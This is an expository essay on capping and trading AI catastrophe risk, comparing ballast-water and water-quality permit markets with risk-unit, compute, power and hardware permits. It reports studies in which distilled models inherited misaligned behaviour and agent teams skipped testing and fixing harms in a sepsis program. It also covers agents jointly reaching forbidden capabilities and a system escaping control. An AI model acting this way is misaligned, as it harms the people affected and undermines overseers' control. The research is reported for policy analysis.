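Horan and Lupi's companion paper models 315 ocean-going ships, sorted by size into 31 classes. The target species are *Corophium* (a small crustacean), mysids (small shrimp) and *Clupeonella caspia* (a small fish), all from the region around the Black and Caspian Seas. The paper assumes that, without controls, each would have a 10% chance of invading in any year. Each class of ship may use any combination of exchange, heating and filtration, including none. That makes eight options per class and about 10^28 combinations for the fleet, though Horan and Lupi could rule out most of them. In principle, a regulator using a market would not have to search these combinations.

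This paper tests subsidies rather than permits because politicians already subsidised Great Lakes shipping and feared driving it away. The results are still relevant to permits, since a ship that earns a fixed payment for each unit of risk it cuts faces the same choice as one that could sell a spare permit at that price. The table shows the fleet's yearly costs on a scale where 100 is the cost of the cheapest way to reach the 5% target.

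| Highest yearly chance of invasion, per species | Least-cost plan | Uniform payment for cutting risk | Subsidy for filters only | Subsidy for ballast exchange only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100.0 | 128.0 | 155.6 | 210.3 |
| 1% | 202.5 | 220.5 | 234.2 | 359.0 |
| 0.5% | 221.1 | 235.4 | 246.3 | 387.6 |

At the 5% target, the uniform payment cost 28% more than the least-cost plan. Horan and Lupi report a gap of 14% at the 0.5% target, but they calculate it as a share of the cost of the least-cost plan for the 5% target. Compared with the least-cost plan for the 0.5% target, the uniform payment cost about 6% more.

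One possible explanation for the gap is that the payment covered all three species together, so ship operators spent money reducing risks that were already within the limit. At the 5% target, the payment reduced the yearly chance of a *Clupeonella* invasion to 1%, compared with 2% under the least-cost plan. A single AI permit covering both cyberattacks and pandemics would have the same defect if the regulator also set a separate limit for each.

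The other explanation is that a uniform rate ignores differences in ships' marginal effects on the total risk. Horan and Lupi think this may be the more important explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with their own formula. If 315 identical ships produce a total risk of 10%, each has a risk of about 0.033%. Even a ship with ten times that risk would have a marginal effect only 0.3% larger than the others'. Most of the extra cost probably comes from pooling the species, and perhaps from the fixed cost of filters, which can lead the owners of a whole class of ships to buy them at once. If so, Feng and Hennessy's unit, though correct, would have saved the fleet very little.

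In their 2005 permit paper, Horan and Lupi compare trading with three fixed rules, each requiring every ship to treat its ballast the same way, by exchanging, heating or filtering it. They found trading cheaper than all three at every risk target they tried. It saved the most at intermediate targets, where some ships could use one method and some another. At the strictest targets, ships had so few choices left that the saving was small, and the cost of running a market might have outweighed it.

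The subsidy results follow the same pattern. Paying only for filters cost 22% more than paying for risk reduction at the 5% target, but only 5% more at the 0.5% target, because most ships needed filters under either scheme at the stricter target. A ceiling on AI risk could likewise be so strict that only one set of safeguards would meet it, and requiring those safeguards would then cost little more than a permit market.

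That holds only if the regulator picks the right technology. At the 0.5% target, a regulator that chose ballast exchange instead of filters would have raised the fleet's costs by 57%. A regulator that chose heating would have missed the target, because in the model heating alone can't bring the *Corophium* risk below 0.7%. A market doesn't require the regulator to choose, but someone still has to estimate how well each technology works in order to set how many permits each ship owes.

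### Numbers that nobody measured

Horan and Lupi took the ships' sizes from official statistics, but most of their probabilities do not come from data. They chose the 10% yearly chance of invasion because it implies a 65% chance over ten years, which fitted biologists' opinion that these invasions were somewhat likely in the near future. They then worked backwards to calculate the risk each ship must carry to produce that total. They based β on the general observation that about one in ten introduced species establishes itself. They took the filters' performance from reports on other organisms of similar size, and gave every ship the same risk per tonne of ballast capacity, whichever ports it had visited. They describe the result as a numerical example that does not depict reality.

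Each ship's risk is calculated backwards from the total, so it is only as accurate as the total. If the true yearly chance of an invasion were 20% instead of 10%, every ship's assessed risk would be about half its true risk. The fleet would appear to have met the 5% target while the true chance remained at about 10%. Trading would still direct precautions to the ships that could take them most cheaply, because an error that affects all ships equally doesn't change their ranking. An error that favours one technology would do more damage. If the model overestimated how well filters work, for example, the market would lead more ships to use them.

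An earlier paper by Horan, Lupi and two colleagues, published in 2002 and summarised by Lovell and Stone, raises a deeper objection. It compares a regulator that knows how each firm's choices affect the probability of an invasion with one that doesn't know the probabilities. The first should set different levels of control for different firms. The second concentrates on the outcomes that would surprise it least, and in the model it should spread control equally across firms, which supports ordinary rules that require every firm to use the same technology. Trading shifts precautions from one firm to another based on estimates of each firm's risk, so those estimates must at least be good enough to tell the firms apart.

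### What regulators did instead

No regulator appears to have adopted the permit scheme. California's permits resembled the scheme in part, since Horan and Lupi describe them as essentially based on modelled risk. The state tied them to ballast exchange but let ships use other technologies that reduced the risk by a similar amount. Horan and Lupi mention no trading of these permits.

Internationally, governments chose uniform standards. They adopted the Ballast Water Management Convention in February 2004, and it took effect in September 2017, according to the UK Government's impact assessment. The convention first required ships to exchange at least 95% of their ballast water at sea, then phased in limits on the concentration of living organisms in discharged water. Port inspectors can sample the water, but samples are unreliable, and in practice ships comply by installing an approved treatment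 system. Regulators therefore rely on an estimate of how well the equipment works, but they make it only once for each type of equipment, and ships that do better than the standard cannot sell the surplus.

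## Adding and trading the risks of different AI systems

AI systems are less independent of one another than ships are, because they can share flaws and work together. One developer's 500 risk units therefore can't always replace another's.

### Two systems of 500 units each

Suppose two AI systems each have a 500-in-a-million chance (500 units) of causing a catastrophe this year. If they fail independently, their combined risk is just under 1,000 units. If they always fail together, perhaps because they share a flaw, their combined risk is 500 units.

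Partial dependence gives totals in between. The chance that at least one system fails is *p*₁ + *p*₂ minus the chance that both do, which is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

ρ is the correlation between the failures. It ranges from 0, when the failures are independent, to 1, when the two risks are equal and the failures always coincide. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study two AI models making the same mistake. With a correlation of 0.36, the two systems would have a joint failure risk of 180 units and a total risk of 820 units.

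Common causes therefore make the simple sum too high, which leaves a safety margin. Trading can use up that margin. If the two systems always fail together and one developer sells 250 permits to the other, the systems' risks become 250 and 750. Their combined risk rises from 500 to at least 750, although the developers still hold 1,000 permits between them.

Now suppose that each system has 500 units of risk on its own, but running both creates another way for a catastrophe to happen, with a probability of 400 in a million. The total is then about 1,400 units, but the results from testing each system separately add up to only 1,000.

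Testing each system in isolation misses any catastrophe that needs both, so here the total risk exceeds the sum of the separately measured risks. The sum is a reliable upper bound only if the regulator assesses each system with the other present and counts every catastrophe to which that system contributes. Each system would then owe about 900 units. The sum of 1,800 is a cautious overestimate, because it double-counts any catastrophe that needs both systems.

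Assessors should not base a developer's charge on how much the total risk would fall if the developer withdrew its system. When two systems always fail together, withdrawing either one leaves the total unchanged, so neither system would require any permits.

| How the systems are related | True total (units) | Sum, each assessed alone | Sum, each assessed with the other present | Sum of the reductions from withdrawing each |
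|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 999.75 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999.5 |
| Failures always coincide | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Extra joint route of 400 units | about 1,400 | 1,000 | about 1,800 | about 1,800 |

When systems are assessed together, the first developer's obligation rises from 500 to 900 once the second releases its system, even though the first has changed nothing. Splitting the risk from the joint route equally would lower each obligation to 700, but a company could still raise its rival's costs by releasing a product.

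### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Nobody can measure how often AI catastrophes coincide, but researchers have measured how often ordinary errors do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even from different companies. On questions about Colombian law, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

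Using models from different families reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models from a set of 15 open models judge the same claims, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly.

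Correlation between failures matters most when one AI system checks another. Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% will both be wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 5% of the time if they are not. A developer that claims 500 units of risk by assuming its checker fails independently could have 5,000. Correlation raises the total risk when both systems must fail to cause a catastrophe, but lowers it when either can cause one alone.

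### Shared data and teachers

Models can also inherit traits from one another through distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) trained students only on number sequences from a teacher with some trait, such as a liking for owls or broadly misaligned behaviour, and the students acquired the trait. According to Nature Asia's summary, the chosen traits were simple and the mechanism is unclear.

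Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether subliminal learning requires teacher and student to be copies of the same model. They used small models and animal preferences, and counted a transfer when a student favoured the animal more than every control did. In one family of models, transfer occurred in 97% of runs with matching models, and the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, transfer occurred in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. In a second family, transfer occurred in 48% of runs when the models shared only their training text, and in 37% when they shared neither text nor starting weights.

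AI systems that share a base model or teacher model seem much more likely to share a flaw, though unrelated systems can share one too. A regulator could require developers to declare their base models and teacher models. If it found a flaw in one system, it would know which others to reassess, and might have to raise several risk estimates at once.

### When groups behave worse than their members

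Some experimental evidence supports the case of harm in combination. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to single AI agents and to organisations of agents. The organisations met the business goals better but followed ethical guidelines less closely. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, organisations scored 2.92 points lower than single agents on a seven-point ethics scale. The gap was 2.27 points after the researchers excluded cases where an agent had refused the task.

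*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share a single agent's program caught. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But when the task was to recommend news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Tests of a single agent are therefore poor predictors of how a team will behave, at least for Claude models, the only ones in the study.

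Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to fix any harm they found. Appointing a safety lead and circulating a written safety specification largely closed the gap.

Those agents shared a goal, whereas rival developers' systems would serve different customers. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each worked for a different user and drew on one computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent serving everyone, though this measures performance rather than danger. In a clinic-booking task, better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. How well a group of agents works seems to depend partly on shared rules, which no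 single developer controls.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together even when neither can reach it alone, but the proof doesn't show how often this happens. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) counts risky combinations of "skills", which are add-ons that give agents abilities such as reading files or sending data. Of the 211,575 possible pairs among 651 skills that had passed individual inspection, an automated scan flagged 22% as risky, but human reviewers confirmed only about 18% of the flagged problems. Some models also refused to use the dangerous combinations. A regulator that charged for every flagged pair would therefore charge far too much, while one that inspected skills individually would miss all the risky pairs.

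### Catastrophes of different sizes

Permits are also unequal when they cover events of different severity. Safety standards define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes, but a risk unit measures only the probability of crossing a threshold.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of risk from a cyberattack that would kill 60 people, just above the threshold in California's SB 53. The expected number of deaths is 0.006. If the developer eliminates this risk and sells its permits to a company whose system might kill all eight billion people, the expected number rises to 800,000, even though the total assessed risk stays the same.

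A *trading ratio* could correct for this by setting how many of one source's permits are needed to replace one of another's. Holland and Yates (2015), in *Optimal trading ratios for pollution permit markets*, trace the idea to a 1972 paper by Montgomery, who saw that permits shouldn't trade one for one if some sources do more damage. With full information, the right ratio is the ratio of the sources' marginal damages. In this example, counting only deaths, it would be about 133 million to one, which would effectively ban the trade.

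Separate caps are more practical. In the Chesapeake Bay, regulators set separate limits for nitrogen, phosphorus and sediment, and expect polluters to offset any increase with an equal cut in the same pollutant. An AI regulator could divide 1,000 units into 600 for cyberattacks, 300 for pandemics and 100 for loss of control. Nobody could then use cheap cyberattack permits to cover the risk of losing control.

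The regulator would have to choose this division without knowing what each kind of risk costs to reduce, and spare permits under one cap couldn't relieve a shortage under another. Each market would also have fewer traders. If only one developer had a system capable of escaping control, it would have nobody to trade with, and the cap would simply limit that company's risk. Some risks also fit more than one category, since a system might escape control through a cyberattack. Counting such a risk under both caps is safer than leaving a gap, but it makes the charge too high.

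### A ratio for uncertain estimates

Two developers may both report 500 units, although one has years of test data and the other has little more than expert opinion. Water-quality markets have a similar problem. Instruments can measure the pollution that a sewage works discharges through a pipe, but regulators have to estimate fertiliser runoff from a farm because it washes off across whole fields.

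The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually handles this uncertainty with a trading ratio. In *Accounting for Uncertainty in Offset and Trading Programs* (2014), a memo to the governments around the Chesapeake Bay, the EPA asks for a ratio of at least two to one when a sewage works buys credits from a farm. The farm must cut an estimated two pounds of nitrogen for every extra pound the sewage works releases. The ratio can fall to one to one if the farm is monitored as closely as the sewage works is, which rewards better measurement. An AI regulator could likewise give a lower ratio to developers that open their systems to outside testing.

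*Point-Nonpoint Heresy?!* (Horan and Shortle, 2014) reports that trading ratios are always above one in practice, but that economic theory supports ratios either above or below one. Farm runoff varies with the weather, and it varies less when a farm pollutes less. Cutting a farm's pollution therefore also reduces the risk of unexpectedly high pollution, which favours a ratio below one. But nobody knows exactly how well a given farming practice works, and this uncertainty grows with the size of the cut, which favours a ratio above one.

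For example, take a farm whose runoff averages 100 tonnes with a standard deviation of 50 tonnes. If the effect of its controls is uncertain by 20%, a planned cut of 50 tonnes lowers the standard deviation to 27 tonnes. If the effect is uncertain by 50%, the same cut lowers it only to 37 tonnes, and a planned cut of 80 tonnes lowers it even less, to 46 tonnes.

This variability matters to Horan and Shortle because they assume that damage grows faster than pollution. Their formula for the best ratio *t*, when the regulator has also issued the right number of permits, is

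1 − 1/*t* = cov(*D*′, ∂*r*/∂*z*) / E(*D*′).

*D*′ is the damage from one more unit of pollution, ∂*r*/∂*z* is the change in runoff from a little more effort, cov measures how much the two vary together, and E is an average. Probability differs from pollution because doubling the chance of a given catastrophe exactly doubles the expected harm. *D*′ is therefore constant, so the covariance is zero and the best ratio is one. A system equally likely to have 400 or 600 units of risk is exactly as dangerous as one known to have 500.

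That holds only if the assessed risk is the average of the possible values. Experts often give a middle estimate instead, with the true value equally likely to be higher or lower. Suppose the middle estimate is 500 units, the 95% range runs from 50 to 5,000, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The average is then about 1,000, so the system should require about twice as many permits as it would under the middle estimate.

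By the same logic, cuts to this system's risk are worth twice their assessed value. A safeguard that halves the risk removes about 500 units on average, but lowers the assessed risk by only 250. If the buyer's risk is well measured, the right trading ratio is therefore one-half. The EPA's two-to-one ratio would be right only if the safeguard delivered a quarter of its claimed effect on average. It would be simpler to use the average as the official estimate and keep ratios for correcting bias. Some bias is likely because the most overstated cuts are the cheapest to sell.

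### What a ratio does to a trade

In the invented market with three developers, A has 600 permits, B has 300 and C has 100, and each must cut 200 units of risk if nobody trades. Suppose the regulator doubts A's safeguards and requires A to cut 1.5 extra units for every permit it sells. A cuts another 46 units and sells 31 permits at $36.9m each. The assessed total risk falls by 15 units, and the true total stays within the ceiling as long as A's extra cuts achieve at least two-thirds of the claimed reduction.

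| Units A must cut per permit sold | Permits sold | Permit price | Total assessed risk (units) | Total cost of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 146 | $25.4m | 1,029 | $8.2bn |
| 1 | 100 | $30.0m | 1,000 | $9.0bn |
| 1.5 | 31 | $36.9m | 985 | $9.8bn |
| 2 | 0 | – | 1,000 | $10.0bn |

At a ratio of two to one, trading stops. A's next unit of risk costs $20m to cut, so each permit would cost it $40m to supply, and B and C can cut a unit themselves for the same price. A, whose system the regulator understands least, then stays at 600 units instead of falling to 500. Horan and Shortle warn that a high ratio in water markets can mean the most unpredictable source makes no cuts.

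A ratio below one pushes the assessed total above the ceiling, so a regulator that treated 1,000 units as a firm limit would have to issue fewer permits. Holland and Yates see an advantage in letting the total move, because a regulator that doesn't know what cuts will cost can choose ratios that allow more pollution when cuts turn out to be expensive and less when they turn out to be cheap. In their calculations for a global carbon market, the gains over ratios based on damage ranged from substantial to trivial. Letting the total move suits a carbon market better than it suits a limit on catastrophe risk.

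Regulators have other ways to discount doubtful cuts. A Chesapeake Bay Program presentation lists several from a 2003 EPA policy, including conservative estimates and retiring a share of the credits. These discounts compound. If a regulator halves the estimated cut, requires two units of cuts for each permit and retires a tenth of the credits, a developer that cuts 100 units can sell only 22.5 permits.

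### Credits for protective systems

Some AI systems might reduce the risk from others, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them. Without a reward, a developer would invest too little in such a system, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Permits could provide that reward, but it is easy to pay for the same reduction twice.

Suppose A and B each hold permits for 500 units of risk under a ceiling of 1,000, and a new developer, D, releases a tool that cuts A's risk from 500 to 400. If the regulator assesses A with the tool present, A has 100 permits to spare and can sell them to B. If D also earns 100 credits for the tool and sells those, total risk can reach 1,100. The regulator therefore has to credit the reduction to either A or D. If A gets the credit, D must persuade A to pay for the tool. If D gets it, the regulator must require A to hold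 500 permits, as though the tool didn't exist.

Water markets also restrict who can earn credits. A seller must first meet its own obligation, as EHS Daily Advisor's *Special Topics in Environmental Management* (2019) explains, and can't sell cuts it has already promised under another programme. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Trading Away Clean Water*, an advocacy group's critique of Maryland's draft rules, complains of "paper credits" with no real reduction behind them. Credits for AI would face the same complaint, since D might have released a profitable tool without them. A developer could even release a dangerous model and then sell protection against it, unless the regulator charged it for the danger first.

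The size of a credit also depends on how closely the protective system's errors match those of the system it protects against. A model with a 10% error rate that checks one with a 5% error rate would expose, by disagreeing, 90% of the other model's errors if the two models' errors were independent, but none if it made all the same mistakes. A checker built on the same base model as its target should therefore earn a smaller credit until tests on the pair justify a larger one.

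Credits can also fail after the sale. The EPA memo says ratios are a poor remedy for this. It recommends verification and leaves the buyer responsible for meeting its own permit. Some programmes keep a reserve of credits as insurance. If D went bankrupt and its tool stopped working, a reserve could supply replacement permits, but the extra risk the buyer had taken on would remain until someone reduced it.

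### Recalculating the whole portfolio

The most accurate remedy would be to recalculate the combined risk of all systems before each trade and block any trade that takes it over the ceiling. The regulator would need more than the joint failures of each pair of systems to do this. Suppose three systems have 500 units of risk each, and every pair has 180 units of joint failures. The combined risk is 1,140 units if every joint failure involves all three systems, and 960 if none does.

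Chen (2026) proves the general point in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and also tests 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%), although the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on so few problems.

Ten systems form 1,013 groups of two or more, including 45 pairs. Most of these groups pose no special danger, but someone has to work out which ones do. Full recalculation would also make permits harder to trade. A buyer couldn't know how much risk a permit covered until the regulator had finished recalculating, and a sale between B and C could change how many permits A needed.

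A simpler compromise is for the regulator to let developers trade one for one, hold back part of the ceiling to cover interactions, and recalculate the portfolio perhaps once a year. If it held back 200 of the 1,000 units in the invented market, developers would have to cut 800 units instead of 600. The permit price would rise from $30m to $40m, and the total cost of the cuts from $9bn to $16bn. The reserve would still cover only half of the 400-unit joint route in the earlier example.

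## Permits for compute or for releases instead of risk

Several writers would rather ration something a regulator can count, because the combined risk of many AI systems is so hard to estimate. Three proposals from 2026 would ration computing power or hardware. A simpler idea is to sell permits for a fixed number of training runs each year.

### Compute permits with a risk multiplier

In Christoph's capped market for training compute, a multiplier based on independent evaluations raises or lowers the number of permits a developer needs, depending on its safeguards. The regulator identifies high-stakes training runs by the amount of compute and other signs of what the model will be able to do. Christoph relies on random audits and escalating penalties to make cheating more expensive than complying. He wants safety work to save developers money, and he would spend auction revenue on audits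 and evaluation in countries that lack them.

He gives no figures, so these are invented. Suppose one permit covers 10^24 operations and costs $1m. A run of 10^26 operations needs 100 permits at a multiplier of 1, 200 at a multiplier of 2 and 50 at a multiplier of 0.5. A developer whose safeguards lower its multiplier from 2 to 0.5 saves $150m.

The multiplier also loosens the cap on compute. If every developer earns a multiplier of 0.5, together they can use twice as much compute as the permits nominally cover. That may be acceptable, since the purpose is to allow more computing where it is safer, but the outcome then depends on setting the multipliers correctly.

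The right multiplier would be proportional to the risk per unit of compute, and multiplying that by compute gives the risk. Suppose one developer has an assessed risk of 500 units from a run that uses 100 units of compute, and another has the same risk from a run that uses 1,000. Their multipliers should be 5 and 0.5, so each owes 500 permits. Because the compute figures cancel out, metering them precisely doesn't reduce the effect of errors in the risk estimate on the number of permits.

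A regulator could keep multipliers between 0.5 and 2, so that no company could argue its obligation down by more than a factor of four. But a system that carried 100 times as much risk per unit of compute as another would then need at most four times as many permits per unit. Christoph compares his scheme to bank regulation, where the capital a bank must hold depends on how risky its assets are, and he accepts that both invite gaming.

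Trout (2024) proposes a mandatory fee for each large training run, and in return the government would cover disaster losses. Trout would base the fee on "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for how efficiently the algorithms use them. This avoids estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but Heim and Koessler (2024) consider effective compute much harder to measure than plain compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*.

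### An efficiency market for running models

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, proposes tradable allowances to reduce AI's energy use and help academics and small companies compete. Each allowance would let a company use a set amount of electrical power, such as one megawatt, to run models for consumers. Bornstein and Bedi exempt training because they fear that capping it would damage research. Companies above a certain size would receive allowances free, partly to discourage them from moving abroad, and would face "harsh" but unspecified penalties for using more power than their allowances permit.

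Each company's allocation is

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*.

*O* is the number of operations the company performs, perhaps averaged over two years. *B* is a benchmark for the power needed per operation. *C* is an adjustment, normally 1, which the regulator could lower for a company that broke the rules or used dirty energy.

Suppose two companies each perform 1,000 operations, counted in some large unit, and the benchmark is one allowance per operation, so each company receives 1,000 allowances. The first needs only 0.8 allowances per operation, so it has 200 to sell. The second needs 1.2 and has to buy 200.

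Because *O* follows each company's own use, the total number of allowances isn't fixed. If every company doubles its use and the regulator tightens the benchmark by 20%, the total rises by 60%. The scheme therefore limits the power used per operation more than it limits total power or computing.

Bornstein and Bedi also model how a company would respond. The company chooses the number of operations *x* that maximises

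−*x*^(−*k*) − *ax*.

The first term is the loss from poor performance, which shrinks as the company uses more operations, at a rate set by *k*. The second is the cost of computing, at *a* per operation. Without permits, the best choice is *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). If permits trade at *b* per operation, the best *x* falls to (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)). With *k* = 1 and both *a* and *b* at 0.01, the company cuts its use from 10 operations to 7.1. It is better off than without permits if its free allocation covers more than about 8.3 operations, because it can sell the permits it doesn't use.

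But the model takes the permit price as given. If every company were identical and had permits for nine operations, all would want to sell at that price and there would be no buyers. The price would fall until each used all nine, and each would be slightly worse off than without the scheme. The model also treats the allocation as fixed, although the formula gives more to companies that compute more. With a two-year average, an extra operation today would add about half an operation's worth of allowances in each of the next two years, which removes much of the reason to cut back.

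The scheme is not meant to reduce catastrophe risk and would do little to reduce it. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses around 10^27 operations a year to answer users, about as many as it takes to train one leading model. The scheme exempts training, so it leaves out a comparable amount of computing. The allowances could even discourage some safety measures. A company that ran a second model to check every answer, using 20% more power, would need 20% more allowances.

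### Permits to build chips and robots

The third proposal is part of *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that suggested a limit on each company's monthly risk. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

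In the scenario, governments confine AI-run industry to monitored economic zones and let production of robots and computing hardware grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and the computing power of five billion H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip. Robot permits sell at auction for about $200,000 each, so 80 million of them would be worth about $16 trillion. The revenue pays for a "Citizen's Dividend" to the public.

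Accounts of the growth limit differ. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, put it at one doubling a year, though they may mean economic growth rather than hardware. Over five years, quadrupling every year multiplies the total by 1,024, while doubling every year multiplies it by 32.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the two governments enforce it by controlling the supply of new chips, tracing the existing ones and moving them to data centres that both sides can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to build a decisive AI with the chips that stayed hidden.

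The plan relies mainly on direct regulation to protect against catastrophe. Both countries limit how capable AI systems may be, raise that limit together, and keep the most capable systems in guarded data centres. The permits, which are capped, auctioned and tradable, slow industrial growth and raise money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* treats them as equivalent to a tax on capital that funds a basic income, with the advantage that a company has to pay before it builds anything.

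### Selling a fixed number of training runs

A regulator could instead allow, say, two frontier training runs a year and auction the rights. Such runs are few enough to count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that each company would carry out one or two a year. Four companies would then carry out between four and eight, so a limit of two would be a severe restriction.

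An auction selects the projects developers expect to be most profitable, which may not be the safest. The following figures are invented.

| Project | Expected profit | Assessed risk (units) | Profit after paying $30m per risk unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $20bn | 600 | $2bn |
| Q | $18bn | 400 | $6bn |
| R | $15bn | 100 | $12bn |
| S | $12bn | 50 | $10.5bn |

P and Q can outbid the others, and their combined risk is 1,000 units. Choosing R and S instead would reduce the total risk to 150 units and lower the developers' profits by $11bn. If the winners also had to pay $30m per risk unit, R and S would win the auction, but the regulator would again need an estimate of each project's risk.

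The auction also favours optimists. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous systems, and each would gain $20bn from success and lose $50bn from a disaster. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 1% would pay up to $19.3bn for the right to train. One that puts it at 10% would pay only $13bn. The less worried developer wins, and it probably also spends less on safeguards.

Auctioning permits that each cover one training run of any size gives the winners some reason to make their runs as large as they can afford. A regulator could cap the size of each run, or open the auction only to projects that had passed a safety review. In the second case, the review would provide most of the protection, and the auction would only decide which approved projects went ahead that year.

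### What each kind of permit rewards

| Permit covers | What the regulator can meter | What the cap limits | How a developer can save permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk units | Nothing directly | Total assessed risk | Any safeguard the assessors credit |
| Training compute | Chip-hours | Compute in covered runs | More efficient algorithms |
| Training compute with a multiplier | Chip-hours, but not the multiplier | Weighted compute | Efficient algorithms, and safeguards the evaluators credit |
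| Power for running models | Electricity | Roughly, power per operation | Efficient chips and models |
| Building chips or robots | Machines built | Growth in hardware | Getting more work from each machine |
| Training runs | Number of large runs | Number of large runs | Combining runs into larger ones |

A plain compute cap rewards developers for getting more out of each operation, which may be the opposite of what a regulator worried about catastrophe wants. *AI Cap-and-Trade* presents one example of this as a success. American export rules restricted Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, and one of them, DeepSeek, developed efficient methods that let it match leading models at a fraction of the cost. One company's history isn't enough to tell how much of this was due to the chip shortage. But if scarce compute does encourage better algorithms, a compute cap becomes less effective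 because developers can build more capable models within it.

### How better algorithms raise risk under a fixed cap

*Certified Safe* (2024) forecast that the cost of training a model as capable as those then at the regulatory threshold would fall from over $150m to $1m by 2028, or about 3.5-fold a year. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't loosen a cap on the number of operations. The table therefore assumes that better algorithms alone make each operation three times as effective every year, with a tenfold gain as a faster case.

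It also needs a link between effective compute and risk, which nobody has measured. Suppose that a tenfold increase in effective compute doubles the risk, and that developers use the same number of operations every year.

| Years after the cap begins | Effective compute, threefold gain a year | Risk, threefold gain (units) | Risk, tenfold gain (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
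| 1 | 3 | 1,390 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 27 | 2,700 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 243 | 5,230 | 32,000 |

Even in the slower case, the risk is five times the original ceiling after five years, although every developer complies. Better safeguards could offset some of this increase, but a plain compute cap doesn't reward developers for them. To keep effective compute constant, the regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, leaving 0.4% of the original after five years. Under Plan A's limit, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year, because hardware would grow fourfold and better algorithms would multiply that by three.

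*Introducing Plan A* warns that models which now need a city-sized data centre may eventually need only the hardware of a university laboratory, and that neither country could then be sure the other was keeping the agreement. It gives this as one reason to finish the plan within a few decades.

Improvements after the main training run can have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and that fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model with further examples, usually takes about 1% as much compute as the main run. If the main run needed 100 permits, a developer could then need only 101 in total for a model as capable as one that would otherwise have needed 500 to 2,000.

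### Splitting a run into pieces

Suppose only runs above 10^26 operations need permits. A developer could train a model for 9 × 10^25 operations, stop, and continue with a second run of the same length. Each run is below the threshold, though training the finished model took 1.8 × 10^26 operations. Christoph lists this kind of splitting among the problems his scheme would have to solve.

If every operation needs a permit, splitting up a training run doesn't reduce the number of permits required, but the regulator has to cover a vast amount of harmless computing. The alternative is to add up all the compute behind a model, as a recital in the EU's AI Act suggests, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because many companies may fine-tune the same model many times. They consider a compute measure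 hard to circumvent, since using less compute generally produces a weaker model. This discourages developers from avoiding permits by training a smaller model, but it doesn't discourage them from training a large model in instalments.

Permits for total training compute would still miss risks that arise after training. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that developers now combine several models with other software, and that the dangers increasingly depend on how these are combined and how much computing power is used to run them. A regulator could also require permits for running models, but it would have to charge for enormous numbers of ordinary requests to catch a few dangerous ones.

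### Is a unit that can be counted good enough?

Compute has advantages over risk as a unit for permits. One A100, an older Nvidia chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so reaching 10^26 would take 10,000 of them about a year at full speed, which is hard to do in secret. A developer can estimate the total before training begins, and its cloud provider can confirm it afterwards without seeing the model. *Keep the Future Human*, which calls for hard international limits, chooses compute because it is far easier to control than the capabilities of software. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes compute thresholds as imperfect but among the best available ways to identify models that may be high-risk.

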